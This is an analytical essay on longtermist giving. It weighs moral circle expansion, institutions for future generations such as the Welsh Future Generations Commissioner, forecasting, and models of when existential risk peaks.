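Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply, and the two differ widely for farmed animals. In a 2017 survey, around 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability as humans to feel pain and discomfort. Yet around 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5–6% since 1999.

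These figures are some of the best evidence that wider concern can leave behaviour unchanged, but they slightly overstate the gap. Believing that an animal feels pain isn't the same as caring about it, and giving up meat is a lot to ask of someone who cares moderately. The same person might vote for a law against small cages. The most recent figure is from 2019, before chatbots became common, and none of the figures concerns AI systems. A donor who cares mainly about digital minds would need current surveys on that subject.

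The worldwide trend in behaviour is worse than the trend in attitudes. Anthis and Paez conclude that the moral circle people report seems to be widening in some societies, but the one their choices imply has clearly narrowed, because over 100 billion animals now live on factory farms. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on how much value humanity might achieve, suggests that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

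One reply is that technology could make kindness easier. Acting on concern for animals is hard now because people like meat and the alternatives are worse or cost more. If factories could grow identical meat cheaply without animals, a mild preference for kindness might be enough to end factory farming. A similar preference might be enough to spare digital minds in a rich civilisation that can run its mines with programs that feel nothing. In that case, stated attitudes would predict the treatment of future beings better than they predict what people eat today. The reply fails wherever suffering itself is useful, for example to someone who tortures digital minds to threaten a rival.

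### Trying to widen concern in an experiment

The most direct way to learn whether a message widens concern is to give it to a random half of a group and compare the halves. *Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion* reports three studies of this general kind, with 8,775 participants in all. They tested whether appeals to people's responsibility for future generations can bring distant future people into the moral circle. Two were experiments, and the other repeated the test in five countries. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. In the first two studies, some participants played the leader of a committee that protects future generations.

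If each study had about 2,900 people in two equal groups, it could usually detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An effect can therefore be statistically convincing but too small to matter much, unless the method is cheap enough to reach millions of people.

For the donor's purposes, an effect also has to last. An effect that halved every month would shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten months. Role-play has a further problem, because someone who has just played a guardian of the future can guess which answers the researchers hope to see.

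Moral concern also has to reach the right beings. These studies are about future people, so they bear mainly on the route to a higher P. The case for animal advocacy depends on whether concern for hens or fish spreads to digital minds. A good test would show some people a message about farmed animals, show others an unrelated message, and ask both groups about digital minds several months later. It could also reveal the opposite effect, in which giving more thought to one group leads people to give less to another.

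### Abolition, footbinding and the gods

Anthis and Paez base their argument for this kind of spread mostly on history. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, opposed slavery and supported equality for women and consideration for animals. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the British slave trade, helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and the American abolitionist George Thorndike Angell helped found a similar society in Massachusetts.

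These examples show that the same person can hold several kinds of moral concern, but not that one kind causes another, since compassionate people may simply join every compassionate cause. They are also the cases that a historian looking for a connection would notice, and a fair test would count the abolitionists who never thought about animals. The change in scientists' views on animal consciousness is similarly ambiguous. In 1981 many scientists dismissed the biologist Donald Griffin for raising the subject of animal awareness, and in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the brain structures that generate consciousness. Wider moral concern may have contributed to this change, but so did decades of research on brains.

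There is better evidence that moral campaigns can achieve their own goals. The transatlantic slave trade was highly profitable in the years before the British Parliament outlawed it in 1807, which makes it hard to explain abolition as a business decision. Footbinding, the Chinese custom of tightly binding young girls' feet, disappeared over the first half of the twentieth century. Rose Hadshar studied its decline. According to Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, she concluded very tentatively that the custom would have declined even without the moral campaign against it, but that the campaign probably brought the decline forward in cities by years and perhaps by decades.

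In Ord's terms, the footbinding campaign was an advancement: it brought forward a change that would have come anyway. Advancements add little to the value of a long future, though this one did great good for the girls it spared. A donor who wants to affect the next million years needs changes that would never have happened otherwise, and abolition may have been one.

Moral circles have also shrunk, and the essay *The Narrowing Circle* argues that the usual story of progress leaves this out. According to the summary in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *More to explore on 'Radical empathy'* (2022), modern people often justify excluding a being by asserting that it doesn't exist. Gods and dead ancestors are the obvious examples. Most readers will think it was correct to stop caring about beings who don't exist, but the same kind of factual judgment could be wrong in other cases. A company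 that profits from digital workers, for example, would have a strong incentive to insist that they aren't conscious.

Anthis and Paez accept that expansion isn't inevitable. Some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, but later ones left animals out. Anthis and Paez don't expect societies to exclude groups such as women or children again. They worry more that expansion will stall, because it has been uneven so far. Westerners find eating dogs repellent but barely discuss the welfare of fish, and digital minds could be much stranger to us than fish.

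### Would people get there anyway?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that changing society's long-term values should not be a priority, partly because values change when people reflect on them and partly because groups promoting rival values may cancel out each other's efforts. If future people have centuries to think, they may discover for themselves that digital minds matter. Advanced AI could speed this up if developers built it to learn what people would want after careful thought. The developers' own prejudices would then have less influence.

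Anthis's answer is mostly about timing, since values may become hard to change later. Whoever builds a very powerful AI system might want to fix its values permanently for fear that later generations will disagree with them. Settlers might also leave for distant stars so fast that people whose values changed later could not catch up with them.

Suppose a campaign brings wider concern forward by 20 years in a future of a million years. If nothing permanent happens in those 20 years, the campaign improves 0.002% of the future. If there is a 10% chance that values become fixed in that time, the campaign has a 10% chance of improving the whole future, which is worth 5,000 times as much. So the case for acting now depends almost entirely on the chance that values become permanent soon.

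Wider moral circles among developers would help, but they wouldn't guarantee a good result. Developers might still be selfish in other ways, make a technical mistake, or cut corners in a race with a rival.

Some ways of promoting moral circle expansion could also do harm. Anthis mentions confrontational protests that put people off the cause, and says alignment research can backfire too, by making AI systems more capable. He doesn't think moral circle expansion is especially uncooperative, because he has never met anyone who objected to it out of a preference for a small circle. People seem less attached to a narrow circle than to their religion or family. He expects more resistance to including insects, and still more to including simple computer programs. These are closer to the beings he is worried about, so the easy agreement he has met is weak evidence that people would accept including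 them.

### Kindness or ambition

In his post *Moral circle expansion isn’t the key value change we need*, Stefan Schubert (2022) accepts that values matter but argues that advocates of moral circle expansion have chosen the wrong one. He thinks the greatest threat to a surviving civilisation is that people will recognise who matters and still fail to make the world radically better, for humans and for other beings. The value change he wants is a stronger will to improve the world.

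How far this undermines Anthis depends on how likely and how bad the cruel futures are. Suppose 30% of surviving civilisations become radically better (worth 100), 60% remain mediocre (worth 10) and 10% are cruel (worth −100). Making every mediocre future radically better would add 54 to K, while making every cruel future mediocre would add only 11, so Schubert is right on these numbers. If cruel futures are instead worth −1,000, making them mediocre would add 101, and Anthis is right.

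Each change is also incomplete without the other. Ambitious people who ignore digital minds could build a better world for themselves using those minds' forced labour, while people who care about wild animals but accept the world as it is will leave them to starve. Anthis and Paez expect that people may someday think it wrong not to give wild animals food and shelter after a natural disaster, which would take both a wide moral circle and a great deal of ambition.

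### Choosing a campaign for the far future

If the far future is the reason for funding animal advocacy, the best campaign may not be the one that helps the most animals now. Anthis concedes that alignment has an advantage because it targets one important development, while moral advocacy is diffuse. He suggests that advocates could also narrow their target, for example by trying to ensure that the people who decide how AI develops have wide moral circles, even if the rest of society lags behind.

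Anthis and Paez propose campaigning for the legal personhood of animals. Success might directly help only a few animals at first, but it could make granting digital minds the same status easier later. A campaign for larger cages would help far more hens this decade. A donor would have to choose between that measurable benefit and a legal precedent that courts might never apply to digital minds.

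## Whether institutions can be improved in ways that lower risk

The donor still has electoral reform to consider. Funding it to lower existential risk makes sense only if people can improve an institution on purpose and the improvement makes a catastrophe less likely. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for both. A parliament's decision to set up a committee for the future is evidence that campaigners can win reforms, but not that the committee will prevent a pandemic.

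Estimating how much a reform campaign would lower existential risk means multiplying several uncertain numbers. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning its reform, the reform has a 20% chance of making the government noticeably better, and a noticeably better government would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign's expected effect is then a reduction of 0.002 percentage points. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so good evidence about only one of them leaves the total very uncertain.

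The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes how reform could lower risk. The charity's researchers found it very hard to establish the value of broad improvements. They were unsure what makes politics short-sighted, how much harm this does, and how much removing the causes would change policy.

### Four reforms for people who cannot vote

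John and MacAskill describe their reforms in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), where they attribute short-sighted government to three kinds of cause. Officials may not know what a policy will do in thirty years, they may know but not care enough, or they may know and care but face elections every few years and a budget process that leaves out anything further off. No single reform would deal with all three.

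One proposal starts with research institutes inside government that choose their own topics and publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Better information would help officials, and publishing it would let voters punish those who ignore it. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Congress closed it even though 91% of congressional staff had rated its reports useful or very useful in a 1990 survey, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

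Their next proposal is a permanent futures assembly. A lottery would pick 50 to 250 citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would not have to win votes or raise money, and a government that ignored a representative sample of the public would risk its reputation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, prompted the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But many living Irish voters already cared about abortion, and no government has tried an assembly that speaks only for people who don't exist yet.

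Posterity impact statements would be modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Legislators would have to publish the expected long-term effects of any bill that matters beyond the next two to four years. In a mild version, the only penalty for a harmful bill would be embarrassment. In a stricter one, the bill's sponsors would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. This could work for pension debts or flood defences, where officials can estimate the damage. But for a bill that subsidises gene synthesis, legislators might have to say that nobody knows how it would affect the chance of extinction.

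The most radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations that would have to approve every law. A lottery would choose its members, some of them from a pool of experts, and their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later. In one version, later members of the house set the pensions of earlier ones, knowing that their own successors will do the same to them. John and MacAskill call this speculative.

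Such pensions would do little to reward a house for preventing rare catastrophes. If a careless house left existential risk at 0.2% a year and a careful one cut it to 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years would be about 6% under the careless house and 3% under the careful one. Most of the time no catastrophe would happen under either, and both would collect the same pension.

Early steps towards reform can need few staff. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British parliamentarians, used the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year. In that time it grew to 75 members, helped to create a bill on the well-being of future generations, and pushed Parliament to set up a committee on risk assessment. The bill would have made public bodies assess the effects of their plans at least 25 years ahead, but it never became law.

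### What became of the bodies that governments created

Several countries have gone further and given somebody the job of speaking for future people.

| Body | Created | Main power | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | Writes parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001 | Could delay legislation | Ended after one term, in 2006 |
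| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008 | Could investigate complaints and ask the Constitutional Court to review laws | Became a deputy post in the general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | 2015 | Can make public bodies answer recommendations | Still operating |

The most evidence comes from Wales. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to work towards seven well-being goals and take account of people's long-term needs. A commissioner promotes the law and advises on it. The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, in which public bodies must give evidence and respond to recommendations, though they don't have to follow them.

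The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by members of the Welsh parliament, covers the law's first ten years. One witness compared the commissioner's budget of £1.6 million a year with the almost £30 billion spent by the public sector, or about £1 for every £19,000. By March 2026 the office had carried out only two section 20 reviews, both under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. The first examined how nine public bodies spend £6.3 billion a year, according to the news site Wales247. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review was sometimes enough to produce action. But reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving for them. Her successor, Derek Walker, has nevertheless added a *Section 20 Review* (2026) called Project Ynni.

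The evidence of results is mixed. Wales's Auditor General found that the law was changing conversations and influencing plans, but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit thought and that it was not driving change across the whole system. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to show that the law had caused any decision. In *A year of impact powering change*, the commissioner's office counted 492 occasions on which it gave expert advice in 2025–26, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the advice changed a decision.

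In the best-known case, the Welsh government dropped plans for a new stretch of the M4 motorway in 2019 after Howe had argued against it, although ministers were also worried about the cost. In October 2026, ahead of another announcement about the M4, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) warned against taking Wales "backwards".

These effects are only distantly related to existential risk. The commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has chapters on climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, the economy, food, and AI. The office also helps with a report on future trends that Welsh ministers must publish within a year of each Welsh general election, according to the commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). Such a report might draw attention to engineered pathogens, but the British government, not the Welsh one, controls nuclear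 weapons and foreign policy.

Finland's committee has lasted the longest and has perhaps the least power. It consists of 17 sitting members of parliament, so it costs little beyond a small staff. Once each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It normally handles no bills and can't block any. It gives politicians a regular occasion to think decades ahead, but it is hard to find a law that would have been different without it.

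Hungary and Israel gave their representatives for future generations more power, but soon took it away. Witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the Israeli commissioner's considerable powers led to the post being abolished. Hungary's ombudsman lost his separate office when a newly elected government rewrote the constitution. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government, and that weaker reforms should come first.

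Four cases are weak evidence, and Hungary's government was remaking many other institutions at the same time. If the pattern is real, though, reformers have to trade a body's power against its survival. A body that does ten times as much good each year but lasts four years instead of forty does the same amount of good in total. The Senedd committee looked for a middle course, asking the next Welsh government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court and having parliament, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner.

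In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They promised to take future people's interests into account and noted a proposal for a special envoy. The declaration isn't legally binding. Its most definite follow-up is a high-level meeting to review progress, which will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028, so it is too early to credit the declaration with much.

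### Better judgement inside existing institutions

A donor could help people who already hold power make better decisions instead of creating a new office. The evidence for this approach is stronger because researchers can run experiments and score the results.

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a four-year contest to forecast world events. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, combined the forecasts of thousands of volunteers. It beat the official control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training in how to think about probabilities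 made volunteers roughly 10% more accurate over the following year.

*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes how forecasting teams get their results. Organisers give more weight to people with good records, put the best forecasters together, and help them learn from mistakes and update their views. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, can also do well. In one experiment, a market predicted rates of epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past trends.

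Organisers could learn whom to trust because most contest questions resolved within a year or so, but nobody can build up a record of forecasting extinctions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and specialists in particular risks to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 1% among superforecasters and about 6% among specialists, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Good records on short-range political questions also did not carry over to AI. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

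Forecasting tournaments can help a government judge whether a border clash will spread this year, but they are much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each existential risk.

Yang and Sandberg report that some small groups do better than others at nearly every kind of task, including brainstorming, negotiation and mathematics, and that a single factor accounts for 43% of the variation in performance. How members treat each other seems to matter more than how clever they are. Groups do better when everyone speaks for about the same amount of time and when members know different things. A committee chair could act on these findings immediately without spending anything. But the findings may not apply as well in government, because people in laboratory groups have no careers at stake, while a minister may gain by keeping information from a rival.

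### From better government to lower risk

Even a clear improvement in an institution might not make a catastrophe less likely. Before Covid, experts considered the United Kingdom one of the best-prepared countries for a pandemic, but Founders Pledge notes that it did worse than people had hoped. The experts had measured things like plans and laboratories, which a reformer could also improve, but they hadn't learned how ministers would behave under pressure.

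*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives a more encouraging example. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. An international agreement may therefore have stopped a dangerous technology early. But rain-making was never a very effective weapon, so governments gave up little. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after promising to abandon them.

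The claim that institutions matter has the most data behind it in the case of war between great powers, to which Ord attributes a tenth of existential risk. Established democracies have almost never fought a full-scale war against each other. Political scientists call this unusually strong pattern the democratic peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden factor could explain it away only if that factor were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries.

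But the democratic peace holds only between democracies, which fight plenty of wars against non-democracies. It doesn't cover the great-power wars that people fear most today, which would set the United States against China or Russia. It would cover them if China and Russia became democracies, but foreign donors have little influence over that. The transition could also be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries partway to democracy, with weak institutions, were more likely to go to war, though other researchers dispute this.

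The research better supports protecting democracy where it already exists. If we count the United States, India, Britain and France as democracies, and China and Russia as non-democracies, then six of the 15 possible pairs of these countries are between democracies. If the United States stopped being a democracy, only three pairs would be.

The studies compare democracies with other kinds of government, so they are not evidence for a new voting system in a country that is already a democracy. The democratic peace would support electoral reform only if reform made a democracy less likely to collapse, and the donor would need separate evidence for that. There have also been few great-power wars, so most of the data come from smaller countries. Since 1945, many democracies have been American allies, which may itself have kept them from fighting each other.

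### Why longtermism may suit institutions better than people

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), the philosophers Schmidt and Barrett think the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individual acts. They define institutional longtermism as the view that people who evaluate institutions should often give significant weight to expected long-term effects.

Part of the argument for working on institutions is that they are powerful. The US federal government spent about $6 trillion in 2022, far more than any philanthropist could. A competent state is also useful in almost any crisis, whether a pandemic or a diplomatic standoff. Institutions can have lasting effects, because early choices such as a constitution limit later ones. Technology may also make institutions more powerful and durable, for example if AI surveillance allows a dictatorship to hold power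 for a very long time.

The remaining objections apply more to individuals than to institutions. One person's effort may make no difference to a problem that needs millions to cooperate, but institutions exist partly to get people to cooperate. Longtermism can also seem to demand that people sacrifice their own projects and neglect their families, but a ministry has no family. Most people think a mother may put her own child first, but they would object to a legislator who wrote laws to benefit her friends.

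Schmidt and Barrett also discuss tiny probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value would give up saving a hundred people for certain to take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion, because the gamble saves a thousand on average. Many people find that absurd, and worry that donating to an AI safety group is the same kind of bet. A government usually has a much larger chance of making a difference than a donor does, so it can take the far future seriously without accepting such gambles.

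This argument is weaker for an individual donor. If a government programme has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a donation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing the programme about, the donation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. The objection to tiny probabilities then applies again. Schmidt and Barrett say explicitly that they are not advising individuals to work on institutions.

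They are also more confident about the next few thousand years than about millions. For the shorter period, they suggest making institutions better at improving themselves, by experimenting and learning from the results, so that nobody has to design the perfect parliament now. Dickens's proposal for institutions that keep lowering risk in later centuries is attractive for a similar reason, and it also depends on those institutions lasting.

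### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people could spend less on preventing extinction as they come to think it more likely, because those who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future.

In their model, each person has the same chance *m* of dying in any year, and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both reasons and doesn't care which one kills them. Someone who values their descendants' lives as much as their own can ignore *m* if the population is stable, because a new person replaces each one who dies. Having children is no protection against extinction, though, so *M* remains. For this person, a benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth:

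**value today = (1 − M)^t × value on arrival**

If *M*, the annual risk of human extinction, is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If *M* is 1%, it keeps only 61%. Altruists are proportionally more sensitive to changes in *M* than selfish people. If *m*, an individual's annual risk of death, is 1%, raising *M* from 0.1% to 0.5% increases a selfish person's discount rate from about 1.1% to 1.5% and an altruist's fivefold. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it, and that the resulting neglect could increase the danger further.

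The paper makes one exception for projects that people believe will lower the risk, since they can approve such a project and become less pessimistic at the same time. This exception is large, because lowering the risk is the purpose of a pandemic defence. The model derives how people discount the future, but does not calculate how much they would spend on prevention. The paradox is most convincing for work whose effect on risk people doubt, which includes most institutional reform.

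The effect is also small unless people expect extinction fairly soon. Ord's estimated risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year. Economists' models typically discount at around 5% a year, and experiments on individuals suggest an average of about 33%. Adding 0.18 percentage points to either rate reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 9%. For someone who expects a 2% chance of extinction every year, the reduction is 64%.

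Those pessimists have a reason to prefer work that brings results soon. Cleaner indoor air could prevent infections next winter, so even a high risk of extinction hardly reduces its value. A reform that takes forty years to change how a country is governed would lose much more of its value. Growiec and Prettner want institutions that make collective decisions more farsighted, such as enforced weapons treaties and international coordination on AI safety. If they are right about impatience, however, support for those institutions will be hardest to win when people are most afraid.

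### Competence, emergencies and power

A better-run government is better at whatever it is trying to do, including building dangerous weapons. The Manhattan Project was one of the most competent public programmes in history, and it produced the first nuclear weapons within about three years. If a reform made a government 10% better at everything, it might cut the risk from accidents and neglect by a tenth and raise the risk from deliberate weapons programmes by a tenth. The total risk that this government influenced would then fall by 2% if accidents and neglect accounted for 60% of it and weapons programmes for the rest, but rise by 2% if those shares were reversed. Reforms that help governments verify each other's promises are safer in this respect than reforms that only make governments more capable.

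Trying to protect humanity can also concentrate power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal that governments treat threats to humanity's survival as matters of security. When leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival, they can justify measures that normal politics would not allow. No government represents humanity, so whoever claims to act for humanity may be pursuing the interests of powerful states. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite". They add that a risk, unlike a direct threat such as an approaching army, can be distant and uncertain, so it may be impossible to say when the danger has passed and the special powers should end.

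Cremer and Kemp give historical reasons for concern. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Because of the danger of sudden nuclear war, Americans gave the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack and accepted far more military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of the disaster. But this is a correlation, and governments that are already handling a disaster badly may be quicker to use emergency powers.

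These dangers are serious for some reforms and minor for others. The Welsh commissioner has little power to abuse, since the office can't make a council follow a recommendation. An agency that could search any laboratory in the world could do much more harm. If it removed half a percentage point of existential risk but had a 1% chance of becoming the basis of a permanent dictatorship, it would raise existential risk overall, since such a dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe. A body strong enough to stop a determined government from making a dangerous pathogen is also likely to be strong enough to abuse its position.

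Cremer and Kemp want democratic deliberation, rather than a small group of experts, to decide which risks humanity should accept. These critics of the field therefore favour an institution fairly similar to the futures assembly proposed by John and MacAskill, two of its leading figures. Assembly members who serve for two years and then leave would find it hard to entrench themselves. But when judging a rival country's secret weapons programme, they would have to rely on what the security agencies chose to tell them.

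## Whether the risk that matters falls in this century or later

An institution that lasted for centuries could prevent catastrophes long after today's pandemic defences had stopped working. Dickens based his case for institutional reform on this possibility, because humanity has to survive every century, not only this one. He thought there was only a one in three chance that explicitly long-term work does more good per extra dollar than short-term work, but the question he raised about timing affects all three of the donor's proposals.

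### Halving a constant risk

In Dickens's example, the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is 50%, humanity lasts two centuries on average. At 25% it lasts four, and at 12.5% it lasts eight. So the safer a civilisation already is, the more time it gains from halving its risk again.

He drew on Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which develops a model from an unpublished note by Ord. In the simplest version, every century has the same value, extinction ends all value, and the risk of extinction is the same in every century. Sittler counts only completed centuries, so his averages are one century shorter than Dickens's, but the gains from reducing risk are the same.

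Those gains depend on how long the reduction lasts:

| Risk per century | Average future | Gain from halving this century's risk only | Gain from halving risk in every century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 2 centuries |
| 25% | 4 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 4 centuries |
| 12.5% | 8 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 8 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 100 centuries |

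Halving only this century's risk yields the same gain whether risk is high or low. When risk is low, each percentage point removed protects a longer expected future, but halving the risk removes proportionally fewer points. Dickens's argument depends on the assumption in the last column, that someone acting today can halve the risk for all time. An institution that removed every risk for 300 years and then collapsed would add only three centuries to humanity's expected future.

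Risk might not stay constant. Sittler points out that if a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, produce most of the danger, then surviving a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that humanity had dealt with them. But Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most balls are harmless but a black one destroys civilisation. If the urn never empties, the risk persists. Even if the urn is finite, humanity might not survive emptying it. If humanity had to develop 500 more technologies, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

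### Why the safe futures dominate

In a comment on Dickens's essay, Carl Shulman objected that a constant 50% risk per century implies about a 10^-3000 chance of surviving a million years, a typical span for a mammal species. At 25%, the chance is about 10^-1250. He called this absurd, since nobody has evidence that could justify such certainty. A reasonable person gives some probability to futures in which risk falls and stays low, and those futures are so long that they dominate the average.

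Suppose someone is 90% sure that existential risk will stay at 50% per century, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Humanity lasts two centuries on average in the first case and about 5,000 centuries in the second, so the second case accounts for more than 99% of the expected centuries. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 250 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk were certain to stay at 50%.

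Dickens replied that he had assumed constant risk only as an illustration, and that his thesis could still hold if risk declines. The example partly supports him, because permanently halving the 0.01% would add about 500 centuries. But that result assumes nothing else would end civilisation. If something else ended it after 1,000 centuries, the later risk would add up to only about 10%, and halving it would lengthen the average future by less than 3%, compared with about 50% for halving this century's risk.

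The important quantity is the total risk after this century, added up over all the time humanity could otherwise last. An extinction risk of one in a million per century adds up to about 1% over a million years, but makes extinction almost certain over a billion.

### One percentage point, now or later

A model with two periods, this century and everything after it, makes the disagreement easier to see:

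**chance of survival = (1 − risk now) × (1 − risk later)**

Shulman used an existential risk of one in six for this century, taken from Ord's book, and one in six for the rest of history. The chance of surviving both periods is then 69.4%, and cutting either risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.83 points. Neither period deserves priority unless risk is easier to reduce in one of them.

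Dickens offered different numbers, with a 10% risk now and a 90% risk later. The chance of survival is then 9%. Cutting the present risk by one percentage point raises it to 9.1%, while cutting the later risk by one point raises it to 9.9%, a gain nine times as large. He did not think these conditions very likely.

The ninefold advantage also assumes that today's work still has an effect in the later period. If an institution founded now has a one in ten chance of still working when the later danger comes, founding it is worth only 0.9 times as much as work on the present risk. If the risk were one in six in both periods, founding the institution would be worth only a tenth as much. Dickens's argument therefore holds only if most of the remaining danger lies beyond this century, institutions last far longer than Hungary's or Israel's did, and later people are unlikely to build such institutions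 themselves.

The case for putting this century first depends on later risk being modest, or at least on later generations being better able to handle it than earlier ones. Pablo Stafforini suggested in the comments that each generation should reduce the risks only it can influence and leave the rest to its successors. For example, people alive in 2300 can still reduce the risks of 2310, but they can't prevent a pandemic in 2040.

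A percentage point of risk may also be harder to remove in one period than in the other. Another commenter, Alex HT, suspected that halving a risk of 0.01–1% could be much harder than halving one of 1–10%. If later risk is low, there may be little anyone can do to lower it further, but if it is 90%, the first few points might be easy to remove.

### High risk, low value

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high estimate of existential risk can weaken the case for spending money to reduce it, although people who want more spending usually stress how high the risk is. In a more dangerous world, people saved from one catastrophe are likely to be killed sooner by another. If the risk is the same in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. Removing one percentage point is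 worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20% and half a century if it is 2%.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the usual argument. One is to suppose that later centuries are more valuable, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one and the hundredth is worth ten thousand times as much. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as this century if risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%. Lasting reductions help less than one might expect. At 20% risk, an institution that removed a tenth of the risk in every century would add only five-ninths of a century's value, and one that removed nine-tenths would add 45 centuries' value.

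The timing of the risk could change how pandemic defences compare with bed nets. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions, this saves a year of life for about 13 cents. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the reduction would apply throughout that time. If total risk is 20% per century and the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250 per year of life. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at around $100.

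The most promising rescue is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
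| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The danger has to be short as well as temporary. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should take great care. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

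Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall so far. One is that humanity might become wiser, for instance by uniting. A country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so a united humanity would have only 20 times as much reason as that country to prevent it, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. This comparison is only suggestive, because 20 times the reason could reduce risk by more or less than a factor of 20. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord attributes very little risk to natural hazards, and within the solar system a pathogen could travel on the same ships as the settlers.

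Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a better reason. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people he is answering mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can push them towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their resources well, which few people who study existential risk believe.

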